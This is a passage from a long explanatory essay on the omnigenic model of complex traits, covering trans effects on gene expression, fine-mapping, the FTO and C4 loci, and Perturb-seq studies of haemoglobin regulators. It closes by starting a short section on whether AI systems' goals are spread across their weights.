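For the mouse estimates, Liu and colleagues applied GREML separately to the chromosome carrying a given gene and to all the others, and counted every variant on the gene's own chromosome as cis. This definition is broad because it includes many variants far from the gene, so the real trans share should be higher than their estimates.

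The human studies mostly used blood and other tissues that are easy to collect. A variant that changes the mix of cell types in a blood sample can also appear to have trans effects on many genes at once. But this can't explain the results for yeast, which is single-celled, and the methods agree well enough that trans effects probably account for most of the heritability of gene expression. The 70% figure is less certain for the core genes of a particular disease in the relevant tissue.

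Individual trans effects are very hard to detect. Liu and colleagues took the strongest cis and trans association for each gene in one study of blood and measured them again in 913 other people, so that chance would not exaggerate them. The trans effects were consistently much smaller than the cis effects, and only a few were significant. If trans effects account for most of the heritability of expression but almost all are too small to detect, a great many of them must act on a typical gene.

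In yeast, the effects are less scattered. *Genetics of trans-regulatory variation in gene expression* mapped variants that explained more than 70% of expression heritability in 1,012 offspring of a cross. Most of the variation came from trans effects, but nearly all of these traced to 102 hotspots, some of which influenced thousands of genes. A cross contains only the variants that differ between its parents, so it may miss much of the variation in a natural population. Still, the result shows that trans effects can account for most of the variation in expression without every gene having an influence.

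### An example with 100 core genes

Suppose a trait has 100 core genes, each with the same effect (γ = 1) and a genetic variance in expression of 1, of which 0.3 is cis and 0.7 is trans. If the genes vary independently, the covariances are zero, and the cis terms add up to 30 and the trans terms to 70. Variants near core genes then account for 30% of the heritability.

Now suppose that each pair of core genes has a genetic covariance of 0.05. Because each variance is 1, this is also their correlation, and it would be invisible on a graph of one gene's expression against the other's. But there are 4,950 pairs, and each counts twice, so the covariances add 2 × 4,950 × 0.05 = 495. The total rises from 100 to 595, and the share of variants near core genes falls to 30/595, or 5%. The effect depends strongly on the number of core genes:

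| Core genes | Cis terms | Trans terms | Covariance terms | Cis share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4.5 | 21% |
| 100 | 30 | 70 | 495 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 49,950 | 0.6% |

A high trans share therefore requires core genes to vary together so that their effects on the trait add up. If half the pairs had a covariance of +0.05 and the other half −0.05, the terms would cancel and the cis share would return to 30%. A negative covariance raises the trans share only if the two genes have opposite effects on the trait.

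The evidence that this happens is incomplete. Liu and colleagues re-examined data on 2,469 genes whose expression in blood is highly heritable. Among the 10% of gene pairs whose expression was most strongly correlated, the average genetic correlation was 0.12, more than enough in principle. But positive and negative genetic correlations were about equally common overall, and nobody knew which of the genes were core genes for any trait. In *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits*, Ratajczak, Heinig and Falter-Braun (2025) used machine learning to predict core genes for several traits and found that the expression of these genes tends to rise or fall together when experimenters disturb cells. They also found that the effect of disturbing core genes in combination differs from the sum of their separate effects, which the formula doesn't allow for.

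The formula also doesn't determine how many variants produce the covariances. In the example, a single variant could produce all of them by contributing 0.05 to the variance of every core gene in the same direction. It would contribute 100² × 0.05 = 500 to the trait's variance, or 84% of the total, and even a small association study would find it. Cis effects would still account for only 5%, but the trait would hardly be polygenic. To reproduce the observations for height, the covariances must come from very many variants, which the equations allow but do not imply.

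### Regulators of many core genes

Single variants can differ greatly in effect depending on whether their influences on core genes agree. If a variant changes the expression of core gene j by αⱼ, its total effect on the trait is:

effect of the variant = Σⱼ αⱼγⱼ

Suppose a variant acts on 100 core genes and raises or lowers height by 0.01 mm through each. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the total is typically about √100 × 0.01, or 0.1 mm. If the directions are all the same, the total is 1 mm, and the variant explains 100 times as much variance. Liu and colleagues think most heritability comes from variants whose effects through different core genes largely cancel.

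In the omnigenic model, a peripheral master regulator is a gene that pushes many core genes in a consistent direction. KLF14 is probably one. A variant that changes its expression also affects 385 other genes in fat tissue and is associated with type 2 diabetes. Body clock genes are another example. They control the daily cycles of thousands of other genes, and a study of whether people are early or late risers found associations close to almost all the clock genes. By the strict definition, these are not core genes for being a morning person, because they act only through the genes they regulate.

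These examples complicate the search for core genes, because a strong association can point to a master regulator instead. They also show that peripheral genes can be very informative about how a trait works, although association studies may miss some of the most important regulators because of natural selection.

### Omnigenic, polygenic and infinitesimal

"Polygenic" covers everything from a few dozen relevant variants to all of them. Boyle and colleagues introduced "omnigenic" for the extreme case in which nearly every gene active in the relevant cells matters. Fisher's infinitesimal model also describes an extreme case, but it does not predict how many variants affect a trait in practice or explain how any of them does so.

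The omnigenic model combines a claim about how many genes affect a trait with an explanation of why they do, and one can accept the claim but reject the explanation. If 100,000 variants affected height through 100,000 separate routes, with no core genes, the trait would be as polygenic as Boyle and colleagues say and would fit the infinitesimal model just as well. The large number of variants is therefore weak evidence for core genes.

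### The objections of Wray and colleagues

The best-known reply came from Wray, Wijmenga and colleagues (2018), in *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model*. They accepted that very many variants affect common diseases and that most of these variants act by regulating genes. In their view, geneticists who worked with the infinitesimal model had expected this for decades, and "omnigenic" was a new word for the same thing. They mainly disputed the assumption that each disease has a fairly small number of core genes.

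Wray and colleagues called this a strong assumption with little evidence behind it. Apparently healthy people each have about 100 mutations that disable a copy of some gene, which suggests that the body has many backup systems. If a disease develops only when several of these systems are weak at once, a great many genes may have an equally direct role. They argue that a model with that many core genes may be impossible to distinguish from a model with none.

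They also gave a simpler reason why heritability is only weakly concentrated in relevant genes, which is that geneticists don't know what most genes do. The official lists of synaptic genes, for example, bore little resemblance to what specialists knew about synapses. If many relevant genes are missing from the list for a disease, the genes on it will account for only a modest share of the heritability, even if every associated gene has a direct role. This objection is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't explain why genes active in all tissues contribute so much, unless a large share of them also have direct, still unknown roles in schizophrenia or Crohn's disease.

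Wray and colleagues also pointed to differences between patients. They imagined a disease with 100 relevant loci, each with a risk allele at 10% frequency. An average person has 20 risk alleles, spread over 19 loci, and patients usually have more. Two unrelated people both have risk alleles at only about four loci (100 × 0.19²), so hardly any two people have the same set. Even if ten of the loci were in core genes, the combination of risk alleles at those ten would vary from patient to patient. Real diseases involve 10 to 1,000 times as many loci. Finding the core genes might therefore reveal much less about any particular patient than finding the cystic fibrosis gene did.

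The two groups also disagreed about which studies to fund. Boyle and colleagues had recommended sequencing the protein-coding parts of the genome to find rare variants with large effects, since these were the most likely to reveal further core genes. Wray and colleagues replied that such studies had been far too small, and that the limit was the number of people studied rather than the technology. A study of 4,877 schizophrenia patients had not implicated any individual gene, and researchers who studied 7,380 type 2 diabetes patients had concluded that rarer coding variants do not play a major role. Wray and colleagues thought the field should first build larger association studies, using chips that cost less than $40 a sample, and should not let an unproven assumption guide its experiments.

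They added that a small effect in an association study does not make a gene unimportant. Many approved drugs act on genes near common variants with weak effects. A drug can change the activity of a gene's product far more than a common variant does, and it can help patients who don't have the variant.

### The authors' replies

*The Omnigenic Model: Response from the Authors* (2017) had already answered some of these objections, in reply to several other geneticists' comments on the original paper. It conceded that "polygenic" might already include the omnigenic extreme, but pointed out that some people used the word for traits with only 20 genes. It said that one definition of a core gene would probably not suit all traits. It also denied any hostility to association studies, on the grounds that many of the strongest associations should be near core genes.

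Boyle and colleagues were more open to the possibility that there are no core genes than their critics suggested. Their original paper mentioned that some diseases might have none, and that the combined activity of all genes might instead determine a cell's state and thus the risk of disease. When the geneticist Xin He raised a similar idea, they called it a plausible alternative that could be true alongside their own. In 2019 Liu and colleagues defined core genes more strictly and accepted that schizophrenia probably has a very large number of them. This brings them close to the position of Wray and colleagues. If a disease has thousands of core genes with small effects, finding one of them explains little more than finding a peripheral gene would.

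Later work supported parts of both research plans. Association studies kept finding loci as their samples grew, and sequencing became productive once it covered hundreds of thousands of people. But the burden tests that sequencing made possible favour genes that are specific to one trait. Such genes may often be core genes, but they need not be, so the tests do not confirm that a small core exists.

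### What would refute the model

Clear evidence against the omnigenic model would include a large contribution to heritability from variants in DNA that is inactive in the relevant tissue, because regulation within that tissue could not explain it. Boyle and colleagues looked for such a contribution and found hardly any. It would also count against the model if most expression heritability were cis, or if variants near the core genes accounted for most of a trait's heritability. Neither appears to be true of LDL cholesterol, the trait whose core genes are best known. But critics can explain that result by supposing that cholesterol has many more, unidentified core genes.

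In its strongest form, the model predicts that every regulatory variant active in the relevant cells affects the trait. In principle, a single variant with no effect would refute this, but nobody can show that an effect is exactly zero. Even in a study of 5.4 million people, the estimated effect on height of an allele with 30% frequency has a standard error of about 0.04 mm. The study could show that the effect is probably smaller than about 0.09 mm, but a defender of the model could always say that it is smaller than that but not zero.

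The strict definition of a core gene suggests a better test. If the list of core genes is complete, the activity of a peripheral gene should no longer predict the trait once researchers take the core genes into account. The measurements would have to be very good, however. Suppose that a peripheral gene's expression has a correlation of 0.5 with that of a core gene, which in turn has a correlation of 0.5 with the trait. The peripheral gene then correlates with the trait at 0.25, and this falls to zero after adjustment for the core gene. But if measurements of the core gene correlate with its true expression at only 0.8, the adjusted correlation is:

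(0.25 − 0.4 × 0.4)/(1 − 0.4²) = 0.11

In a sample of 1,000 people, this would be clearly significant, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the peripheral gene had a direct effect. Measuring expression in the wrong tissue or at the wrong age would cause the same problem.

The test could also become meaningless, because a defender of the model can reclassify any peripheral gene that fails it as a core gene. If the list of core genes can grow without limit, it could eventually include every active gene, and no result would contradict the model. Researchers would need to fix the list in advance, for example by using inherited disorders, and state how much of the heritability should pass through those genes.

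The most demanding test would use the formula for the effect of a single variant. Researchers would measure how much a variant changes the expression of each core gene (αⱼ) and how much that expression changes the trait (γⱼ), then check whether Σ αⱼγⱼ matches the variant's effect in an association study. If the sum was regularly wrong for variants near peripheral genes, those variants would have to affect the trait by some route other than the core genes. In 2019 the test was impossible for almost any human trait, because hardly any trans effects were known. Experiments that switch genes off one at a time have since made parts of the test feasible.

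### A quantitative model in yeast

If effects spread through a network, a map of that network should help predict them. Natália Ružičková, Michal Hledík and Gašper Tkačik of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) tested this idea in *Quantitative omnigenic model discovers interpretable genome-wide associations* (2024). They chose yeast because researchers already know fairly well which of its genes regulate which others. They treated the expression levels of yeast genes as traits and tried to predict them.

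An ordinary association study estimates the effect of each variant on each gene separately and doesn't show how the effect arises. The ISTA model combines genetic data with a known map of regulation, so it can trace an effect from one gene to the next. Suppose a variant raises the expression of gene A by one unit, each unit of A raises gene B by 0.3, and each unit of B raises gene C by 0.2. The variant should then raise C by 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06 units, so that effect doesn't need a separate estimate.

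This greatly reduces the number of parameters the model needs. With 1,000 genes and one variant near each, there are a million possible effects of a variant on a gene. If every gene has five known regulators, a network model needs only 1,000 local effects and 5,000 links, about 170 times fewer parameters. In the yeast data, Ružičková and colleagues predicted gene expression about as well as a standard association study did, with hundreds of times fewer parameters. They could also separate trans effects by the number of steps between the variant and its target, and estimate how much of the trans variance their map of regulation did not explain.

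The result is good evidence that effects spread through regulatory networks, at least in yeast. If the map had been irrelevant, a model restricted to its links should have predicted much worse. The experiment doesn't test the division into core and peripheral genes, because each trait was the expression of a single gene, whereas height or a disease would depend on many genes together. Liu and colleagues had already written equations for the omnigenic model, although ISTA's *Understanding How Mutations Affect Diseases* (2024) states that nobody had formulated it mathematically before. The ISTA model specifies which genes regulate which, which the earlier equations did not.

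Applying the approach to people will require much better maps. Ružičková describes the yeast study as a proof of principle, and ISTA says that the model is far from medical use. *Predicting the genetic component of gene expression using gene regulatory networks* presents a related method that reconstructs the network from expression data instead of starting from a known map. This method has to assume that the network contains no feedback loops, although genes often regulate each other in such loops.

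*Regulatory network topology and the genetic architecture of gene expression* examines which kinds of network could produce trans effects that are individually small but together account for a large share of the genetic variation in gene expression. The number of regulators per gene and the average strength of regulation were especially important. Networks with hubs, genes that regulate many others, concentrated the trans effects at fewer key loci, much like the hotspots in yeast. If human networks have strong hubs, peripheral genes would differ greatly in importance, and a fairly short list of regulators might explain more of a trait than its core genes do.

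## From associated variants to mechanisms, 2014 to 2026

To explain how a locus affects a trait, researchers have to find out which variant in it matters, which gene that variant regulates, in what kind of cell, and how the cell changes as a result. Few loci for complex traits contain a clue as informative as the missing amino acid in cystic fibrosis, so each step needs its own evidence, and researchers have completed all the steps for only a small number of loci. More recently, some researchers have reduced the activity of thousands of genes, one per cell, and compared the results with genetic studies of traits.

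### Narrowing a locus to a variant

Fine-mapping is the attempt to work out statistically which of the correlated variants in a locus affect the trait. The simplest version assumes that exactly one variant does, and that all were equally likely candidates before the study. In a large sample, the probability that it is variant j is then approximately:

probability of j = exp(zⱼ²/2)/Σₖ exp(zₖ²/2)

where z is a variant's test statistic in the association study and the sum runs over all variants in the locus. Researchers often report a credible set, the smallest group of variants whose probabilities add up to 95%.

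In the earlier example, variant X affects height and has a z of 10, while a neighbour with a correlation of 0.8 has a z of 8. The odds that X, rather than the neighbour, is the causal variant are more than 60 million to one. At a correlation of 0.99, the neighbour's z is typically 9.9, and the probability that X is the causal variant is only 73%. In about a quarter of such studies, the neighbour would have the higher z by chance. A study with three times as many people would typically raise the probability for X to 95%, but at a correlation of 0.999, reaching 95% would take 29 times as many people as in the original study.

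Practical methods allow for several relevant variants in a locus, but the probabilities they assign to variants can be too high. Depope, Bajzik and colleagues (2026), in *Joint modeling of whole-genome sequencing data for human height*, tested two established programs, FINEMAP and SuSiE, on traits simulated from real UK Biobank genomes. They assigned effects to 500 or 1,000 variants on five chromosomes, so they knew which variants the programs should identify. Of the variants that a program gives at least a 95% probability of being relevant, no more than 5% should be wrong. FINEMAP met this standard in only five of 12 scenarios, and SuSiE usually failed in the four where the team ran it.

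Both programs look at one region at a time. The team's own method fits all the variants together, and its error rate rose slightly above 5% in only two scenarios. But the team had first grouped common variants with correlations of 0.6 or more, so the test provides little evidence about whether any method can separate variants that are so closely correlated. Applied to height in 426,462 people, the method found many hundreds of regions with common variants, but only 59 rare variants and gene burden scores. The team expects understanding complex traits to require hundreds of millions of variables measured in millions of people.

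Even a perfect statistical method would not show which gene a variant affects. Many associated variants lie in enhancers, stretches of DNA to which regulatory proteins attach. An enhancer can change the activity of a gene far away on the chromosome, because DNA folds and brings the two together. It may also be active in only one type of cell, or for only a few days of development, so an experiment on the wrong cells will not detect its effect.

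### Obesity and the FTO locus

The strongest association between common variants and obesity lies inside the gene FTO. It consists of 89 correlated variants in two of the gene's introns, which a cell cuts out of the RNA before making the protein. *Systematic assays and resources for the functional annotation of non-coding variants* recounts that researchers at first mainly suspected FTO itself, partly because of experiments in mice. But no variant in the group damaged the FTO protein, and *The importance of considering regulatory domains in genome-wide analyses* notes that gene expression studies found no link between the variants and FTO's activity.

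The variants did correlate with the activity of IRX3, a more distant gene, in human brain samples. Mice without this gene weighed 25% to 30% less than other mice, mainly because they had less fat. These findings made IRX3 a better candidate than FTO, but did not show which of the 89 variants mattered or how.

In *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans*, Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues (2015) first looked for the relevant cells. They compared the locus with maps of active chromatin from 127 samples and found a stretch of 12,800 base pairs that appeared to be an enhancer in fat cells. Gene expression data suggested that the relevant cells were the precursors of fat cells. These can develop into white fat cells, which store fat, or beige ones, which burn it to produce heat. The enhancer's targets in these cells were IRX3 and its neighbour IRX5.

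The team then traced the effect to a single letter, at the variant rs1421085, where most chromosomes have a T and the rest have a C. According to *Human abdominal subcutaneous-derived active beige adipocytes carrying FTO rs1421085 obesity-risk alleles*, the protein ARID5B can attach to the DNA if the letter is T, which limits the activity of IRX3 and IRX5. A C disrupts the attachment site, so the two genes become more active and the precursors tend to develop into cells that store fat instead of burning it.

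A correlation could not establish this, so Claussnitzer and colleagues intervened at several points in the chain. When they reduced the activity of IRX3 or IRX5 in fat cells from people with the risk allele, heat production rose sevenfold. Raising the activity of these genes in cells without the risk allele reduced it. They also used the gene-editing method CRISPR to change the C to a T in cells from a patient, and heat production again rose sevenfold. Because the edit changed only one letter, it separated that variant's effect from those of its neighbours, which no association study could do.

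Laber and Cox (2015), in *FTO obesity variant circuitry and adipocyte browning in humans*, welcomed the work as a strategy for studying other non-coding associations. Later experiments supported parts of the account but complicated it. *Linking the FTO obesity rs1421085 variant circuitry* reports that deleting the corresponding piece of DNA in mice changed the activity of Irx3 and Irx5 and reduced weight gain on a high-fat diet. But the effects on cells depended on where in the body the fat was. *IRX3 Promotes the Browning of White Adipocytes* reports that IRX3 promotes fat burning in fat cells, which contradicts part of the proposed mechanism.

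Sobreira, Aneas and Nóbrega also found that several of the correlated variants alter enhancers, and that these enhancers act on IRX3 and IRX5 in the brain as well as in fat. The effect on body weight could therefore come partly from the brain. The editing experiment shows convincingly that rs1421085 affects fat cells, but it can't show how much of the difference in weight between people comes from those cells.

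That difference is modest. According to *RNAs and RNA-Binding Proteins in Immuno-Metabolic Homeostasis and Diseases*, about 16% of people have two risk alleles, and they weigh at least 3 kg more than people with none. If each allele adds 1.5 kg and has a frequency of 40% (the square root of 16%), the locus contributes a variance of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.5², or 1.08 kg². If weight has a standard deviation of 15 kg, this is about 0.5% of the total variance. The heritability of BMI estimated from whole genomes is 34%, so the locus accounts for roughly 1.4% of the inherited differences. Explaining all of them would take about 70 loci of this size, and no other common locus for obesity has as strong an effect.

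### Schizophrenia and the C4 genes

The one significant region in the International Schizophrenia Consortium's study, on chromosome 6, was hard to narrow down. Correlations between variants extend unusually far there, so hundreds of variants across many genes were associated with the disease. The region also contains structural variation that ordinary SNP chips do not measure directly.

Part of this variation is in the genes for complement component 4, or C4, a protein that helps the immune system mark microbes and debris for removal. The two types of the gene, C4A and C4B, make proteins that differ by only a few amino acids but bind to different chemical groups. People have different numbers of copies of each type. A copy can also be long or short, depending on whether it contains DNA left by an ancient virus. This DNA does not alter the protein.

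Sekar, Bialas and colleagues (2016), in *Schizophrenia risk from complex variation of complement component 4*, compared parents with their children to see which combinations of these forms people inherit on one chromosome. They found that four were the most common, including one with a long C4A and a short C4B and another with two long copies of C4A. They then measured C4 activity in brain tissue from people who had died. *Schizophrenia: Complement Cleaning or Killing* reports that activity rose in proportion to the number of copies, and that C4A was two to three times as active as C4B.

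This let the team estimate C4A activity from genetic data in many more people than they could examine after death. Each combination of C4 genes tends to occur with particular SNPs, so they could infer the genes from the SNPs and predict the activity from the genes. SNPs in the region that correlated more closely with predicted C4A activity were more strongly associated with schizophrenia. Each C4 form also carried its own risk whichever SNPs surrounded it, which is hard to explain if C4 is only a marker for a neighbouring gene. However, C4 was only part of the explanation, because the strongest association in the region was with a group of SNPs some distance away.

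*Complement System in Brain Architecture and Neurodevelopmental Disorders* notes that C4A was more active in brain samples from people with schizophrenia than in samples from people without it. In mice, Sekar and colleagues found that C4 helps to eliminate synapses as the brain matures. People with schizophrenia have fewer synapses in some regions, so too much C4A might cause the brain to remove too many, which *The complement system in neurodegenerative diseases* describes as a suggestion. This is hard to test, because researchers can't edit a child's C4 genes and wait to see whether schizophrenia develops, and mice can't report hallucinations. The link from C4 to C4A activity is therefore much better established than the link from synapses to the illness.

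C4 is part of the strongest common-variant association with schizophrenia, but by a rough estimate it explains well under 1% of the variation in liability, unless its effect is much larger than those of other common variants. For a disease that affects 1% of people, patients are on average about 2.67 standard deviations above the population mean in liability. An allele that multiplies the odds by 1.2 per copy then raises liability by about ln(1.2)/2.67, or 0.068 standard deviations, per copy. If its frequency is 30%, it explains 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.068², or about 0.2% of the variance in liability. With an odds ratio of 1.3, it would explain about 0.4%.

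### Perturb-seq

FTO and C4 were favourable cases because they had the strongest associations with their traits and many laboratories studied them. Height has thousands of loci, so it is hardly possible to study each one as intensively. Mineto Ota, a researcher at Stanford and Gladstone, says in Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease* that geneticists know many variants are associated with disease, but "we just don't understand why". He and his colleagues therefore looked for mechanisms that many genes share.

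They used data from Perturb-seq, an experiment that shows how each gene affects the activity of the others. Researchers give a large pool of cells a collection of guide RNAs. Each guide directs a modified CRISPR protein to one gene, reducing its activity without cutting the DNA. Once the cells have responded, the researchers sequence the RNA in each cell separately, which shows which guide the cell received and how active its other genes have become. If gene B is consistently less active in cells where gene A was targeted than in other cells, A must promote B.

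Perturb-seq avoids some weaknesses of studies that look for trans effects in people. Researchers choose which gene to change, so they know the direction of cause and effect, and the change is much larger than a common variant would produce. But as *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* points out, the standard analysis measures only total effects, so one gene might act on another directly or through a long chain of other genes.

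### Haemoglobin and its regulators

Ota, Spence and colleagues posted *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits* as a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published a later version that December. The study combined Perturb-seq with burden tests on data from 454,787 people in the UK Biobank. Burden tests suited this purpose because they identify the gene and show whether losing a copy raises or lowers the trait. Losing a copy also resembles what Perturb-seq does to a cell more closely than a common variant does.

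The only published Perturb-seq data on nearly all active genes came from K562, a line of leukaemia cells descended from a red blood cell precursor. An earlier team had targeted 9,867 genes, with a median of 166 cells per gene. Ota and colleagues checked which of 468 heritable traits K562 cells could help explain. Variants in the DNA that these cells use contributed more than their share of heritability only for traits related to red blood cells. The team chose three of these traits: the average amount of haemoglobin in a red cell, the variation in red cells' size, and the proportion of newly made red cells that are still immature.

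They first tried the approach on HBA1, a gene that encodes part of haemoglobin. People with a damaged copy have much less haemoglobin per cell. If K562 leukaemia cells are a good model, damage to genes that promote HBA1 should also lower haemoglobin, and damage to genes that suppress HBA1 should raise it. Across 9,498 genes, effects on HBA1 in these cells correlated with effects on haemoglobin in people (p = 3 × 10⁻⁷). Of the ten genes with the largest effects in people, seven had a detectable effect on HBA1, and all seven acted in the predicted direction, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

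The correlation with haemoglobin per cell was also stronger for HBA1 than for any other active gene, even though the calculation used no information about what HBA1 does.

### From genes to programs

The data were not good enough to infer every link among thousands of genes, so Ota and colleagues grouped genes into 60 programs. Genes in the same program tend to become more or less active together, and the method describes each cell's gene activity as a mixture of these programs. Most programs corresponded to recognisable processes, such as making haemoglobin or copying DNA before the cell divides.

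For each program, they calculated the average effect on a trait of losing one of the program's own genes. They also tested whether genes that raise or lower the program's activity affect the trait in a consistent direction. The two results agreed for haemoglobin synthesis but not for two other processes.

Genes that increase the activity of the DNA-copying program tend to raise haemoglobin per cell, but genes within the program tend to lower it. The team proposes that regulators change how long cells spend copying DNA, whereas losing one of the program's own genes interferes with cell division, so cells divide more slowly, grow larger and contain more haemoglobin. Perturb-seq supported this. Turning down regulators changed the proportion of cells that were copying DNA. Turning down program genes hardly changed that proportion, but it slowed growth in a separate experiment.

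Developing red cells need autophagy, the process by which a cell breaks down its own components, to clear out their internal structures. Regulators of autophagy had strong effects on haemoglobin per cell, but the genes in the autophagy program had no effect on average. Ota and colleagues suspect that several of these genes can replace one another, and that their activity only indicates how much autophagy is occurring. This result does not fit easily with a simple version of the omnigenic model, in which regulators affect a trait by changing the expression of core genes. If the autophagy genes were core genes, losing them should also affect haemoglobin. The regulators may instead act through proteins or processes that RNA measurements do not detect.

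The final graph for haemoglobin per cell had five programs and three sets of regulators, with haemoglobin synthesis, cell division and autophagy as its main components. It correctly predicted whether a gene raises or lowers the trait for 43 of 59 important genes (73%), whereas guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The team tested each gene with a graph built without that gene. They also repeated the whole procedure on shuffled data, and the resulting graphs almost never predicted as well.

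In the graph, SUPT5H, a gene that helps cells make RNA, promotes haemoglobin synthesis and inhibits both autophagy and one phase of cell division. All three effects raise haemoglobin per cell. This would explain why people with a damaged copy of the gene have unusually little haemoglobin per cell and can have symptoms of thalassaemia, an inherited form of anaemia. In the omnigenic model's terms, SUPT5H looks like a master regulator whose effects add up.

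Some genes inhibit both autophagy and the later phase of cell division, so they raise haemoglobin per cell by two routes. Others inhibit autophagy but promote that phase, so their effects partly cancel. As the graph predicts, genes that inhibit both had about three times the average effect on the trait. A gene's effects through different programs add up, as in the omnigenic model's sum Σ αⱼγⱼ, with programs in place of core genes.

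The graph also explained some pleiotropy. Most genes that raise haemoglobin per cell reduce variation in cell size, because autophagy and cell division affect the two traits in opposite directions. Among 16 genes with strong opposite effects, the graph predicted 14 correctly. CAD and CALR instead affect both traits in the same direction. According to the graph, they act on haemoglobin through its synthesis and on variation in cell size through a separate program that maintains precursor cells.

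### What the leukaemia cells leave out

K562 cells are a practical substitute for the bone marrow cells that become red blood cells, but they are cancer cells grown in a dish, so experiments in them can't detect effects that depend on other organs or on hormones the culture lacks. Regulatory effects in K562 also hardly correlated with genetic effects on the numbers of lymphocytes or eosinophils, two kinds of white blood cell. Ota and colleagues conclude that the cells in an experiment need to match the trait closely, though not perfectly.

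Yet the K562 data also contained information about some traits that have little to do with red cells, including BMI and the blood level of IGF-1, a growth factor. These correlations seemed to come from genes involved in cell growth and division, which many tissues share. If so, a few experiments may be enough to study some gene programs, while others will need experiments in the right cell type.

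The graph's connection with common variants is weaker. Genes with significant burden results were 6.3 times as common as expected among the top 200 regulators of HBA1, but genes near significant common variants were only 2.1 times as common. Assigning variants to the wrong genes can't fully explain this weaker result, because the same common variants were strongly concentrated near genes in the relevant programs. Since common variants account for most of the heritability of most traits, a graph built from rare damaging variants may not describe how most inherited differences arise. Predicting the direction of an effect is easier than predicting its size. The 43 correct predictions show that the graph captures real biology, but they don't measure how much of the variance in haemoglobin arises through the pathways in it.

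### Common and rare variants in a shared network

Common and rare variants often implicate different genes for the same trait, partly because natural selection affects them differently. These genes might still act on the same processes. Wright, Yang and Ideker (2026) tested this for 373 traits in *Common and rare genetic variants show network convergence*. For 189 of the traits, common-variant and rare-variant studies shared no associated genes.

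The team used a network of 3.85 million links between human genes and proteins. A link could mean that two proteins bind to each other, for instance, or that two genes are active in the same samples. They gave each associated gene a starting score based on its p-value and spread the scores through the network:

final scores = ½Y + ¼WY + ⅛W²Y + …

Here Y is the list of starting scores, and W divides each gene's score equally among its neighbours. Half of a gene's score therefore stays put, a quarter moves one step and an eighth moves two steps. The team did this separately for common and rare variants, then counted the genes that were unusually close to both sets. They compared this count with counts for random genes with similar numbers of links, because a gene with many links is close to almost every other gene.

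In the main analysis, 254 of the 373 traits had significantly more such genes than expected. When other studies of a trait were available, the researchers tried up to 25 combinations of studies and kept the highest score, which raised the total to 283, or 76%. Of these 283 traits, 84 had no associated genes in common. Keeping the best of several scores makes a chance success more likely, so 254 is the safer figure. However, the scores for different combinations agreed well, and a largely independent network gave significant results for 68% of traits.

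In Alzheimer's disease, for example, rare variants implicate the gene PSEN1 and a common variant lies in APH1B. Comparing only the lists of genes would not show that both genes encode parts of gamma-secretase, a group of proteins that cuts the precursor of the amyloid found in patients' brains.

The method cannot show that effects travel along the links. Many links record that two genes have related functions, so the result could mean only that both kinds of study find genes of the right general type. Wright and colleagues also left out variants between genes and assigned every other variant to the gene that contained it. This rule would have assigned the obesity variants to FTO. The networks can also be too large to give a short explanation of a trait. The one for blood glucose was rich in genes for insulin signalling, but it contained 670 genes.

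### Intelligible programs or favourable traits

These results may be evidence that thousands of small effects pass through a few processes that biologists can understand. The haemoglobin graph is the best support, because its predictions could easily have been wrong. If each gene affected haemoglobin by an unrelated route, three processes in leukaemia cells would not predict the direction of each gene's effect in people. The network study covers many more traits but is weaker evidence, because closeness in a network is compatible with many different mechanisms.

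Researchers may also have found mechanisms mainly in traits where they were easy to find. Ota and colleagues chose red-cell traits because they suited the cells being used. That was sensible for a first attempt, but it makes the success a poor guide to other traits. The network study shows a similar pattern. In its main analysis, about 97% of continuous measurements, such as cholesterol, gave significant results, compared with 40% of diseases and other categorical traits. Convergence was also stronger for more heritable traits (correlation 0.61). In the final analysis, 14 of 21 neuropsychiatric traits converged, so the method can work for brain disorders, but we learn much less from a shared neighbourhood in a network than from a graph that predicts directions of effect. Ratajczak and colleagues note that for most traits, both the core genes and the paths leading to them are unknown.

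Both readings may be right, for different traits. Processes that many genes share could be common in biology but visible only when researchers have the right cells. For a fair test, researchers would choose traits regardless of convenience, build graphs for them in advance and check the predictions in new people. Ota's colleague Alexander Marson plans to make similar maps for T cells, which are involved in many autoimmune diseases. These maps would extend the method to diseases, though again to ones for which researchers already know an important cell type and can grow it.

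Red-cell traits are easier to trace to genetic mechanisms than behaviour is. The amount of haemoglobin in a red cell is a property of the cell itself, and biologists already knew the main genes from inherited anaemias. Blood is also easy to collect. *Trans-eQTLs reveal the architecture of human gene regulatory networks* (2026), a preprint, used 43,301 blood samples to map trans effects on more than half of all expressed genes, and inferred 47,554 regulatory links. Researchers cannot take brain samples from that many living people. Behaviour also depends on many types of cell, on the connections between them and on years of development, so it cannot be observed in a single cell in a dish.

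Experiments in better brain cells would not close what Matthews and Turkheimer call the mechanism gap, because some genetic effects on behaviour pass through the world outside the body. In Jencks's example, where red-haired children get less schooling, Perturb-seq in pigment cells could reveal how the alleles make hair red, but not why those children get less schooling.

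## Whether the goals of AI systems are spread across network weights

A geneticist can measure a person's height without knowing any of the variants behind it. Similarly, people who study AI systems often ascribe a goal to a system because the goal explains or predicts its behaviour, without knowing what in the system produces it. Most current systems are artificial neural networks, which are long formulas that turn an input, such as a text, into an output, such as the next word. The formula contains numbers called weights, often billions of them, and training adjusts them until the outputs score well. No programmer writes a goal into a particular weight. A network's goals might therefore be spread over its weights, much as the variants that affect height are spread over the genome, or they might be located in some part of the network.

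### What behaviour implies about the inside

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a definition on which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming the goal predicts its behaviour well. Assuming that a mouse in a maze wants the cheese predicts its turns well if it keeps turning towards the cheese, but not if it wanders at random. The definition depends only on behaviour, so two mice with very different brains could satisfy it equally well.

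Part of the goal may even lie outside the animal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. In a maze where only the cheese is yellow, an observer would say the mouse wants cheese, although nothing in its brain distinguishes cheese from a yellow ball.

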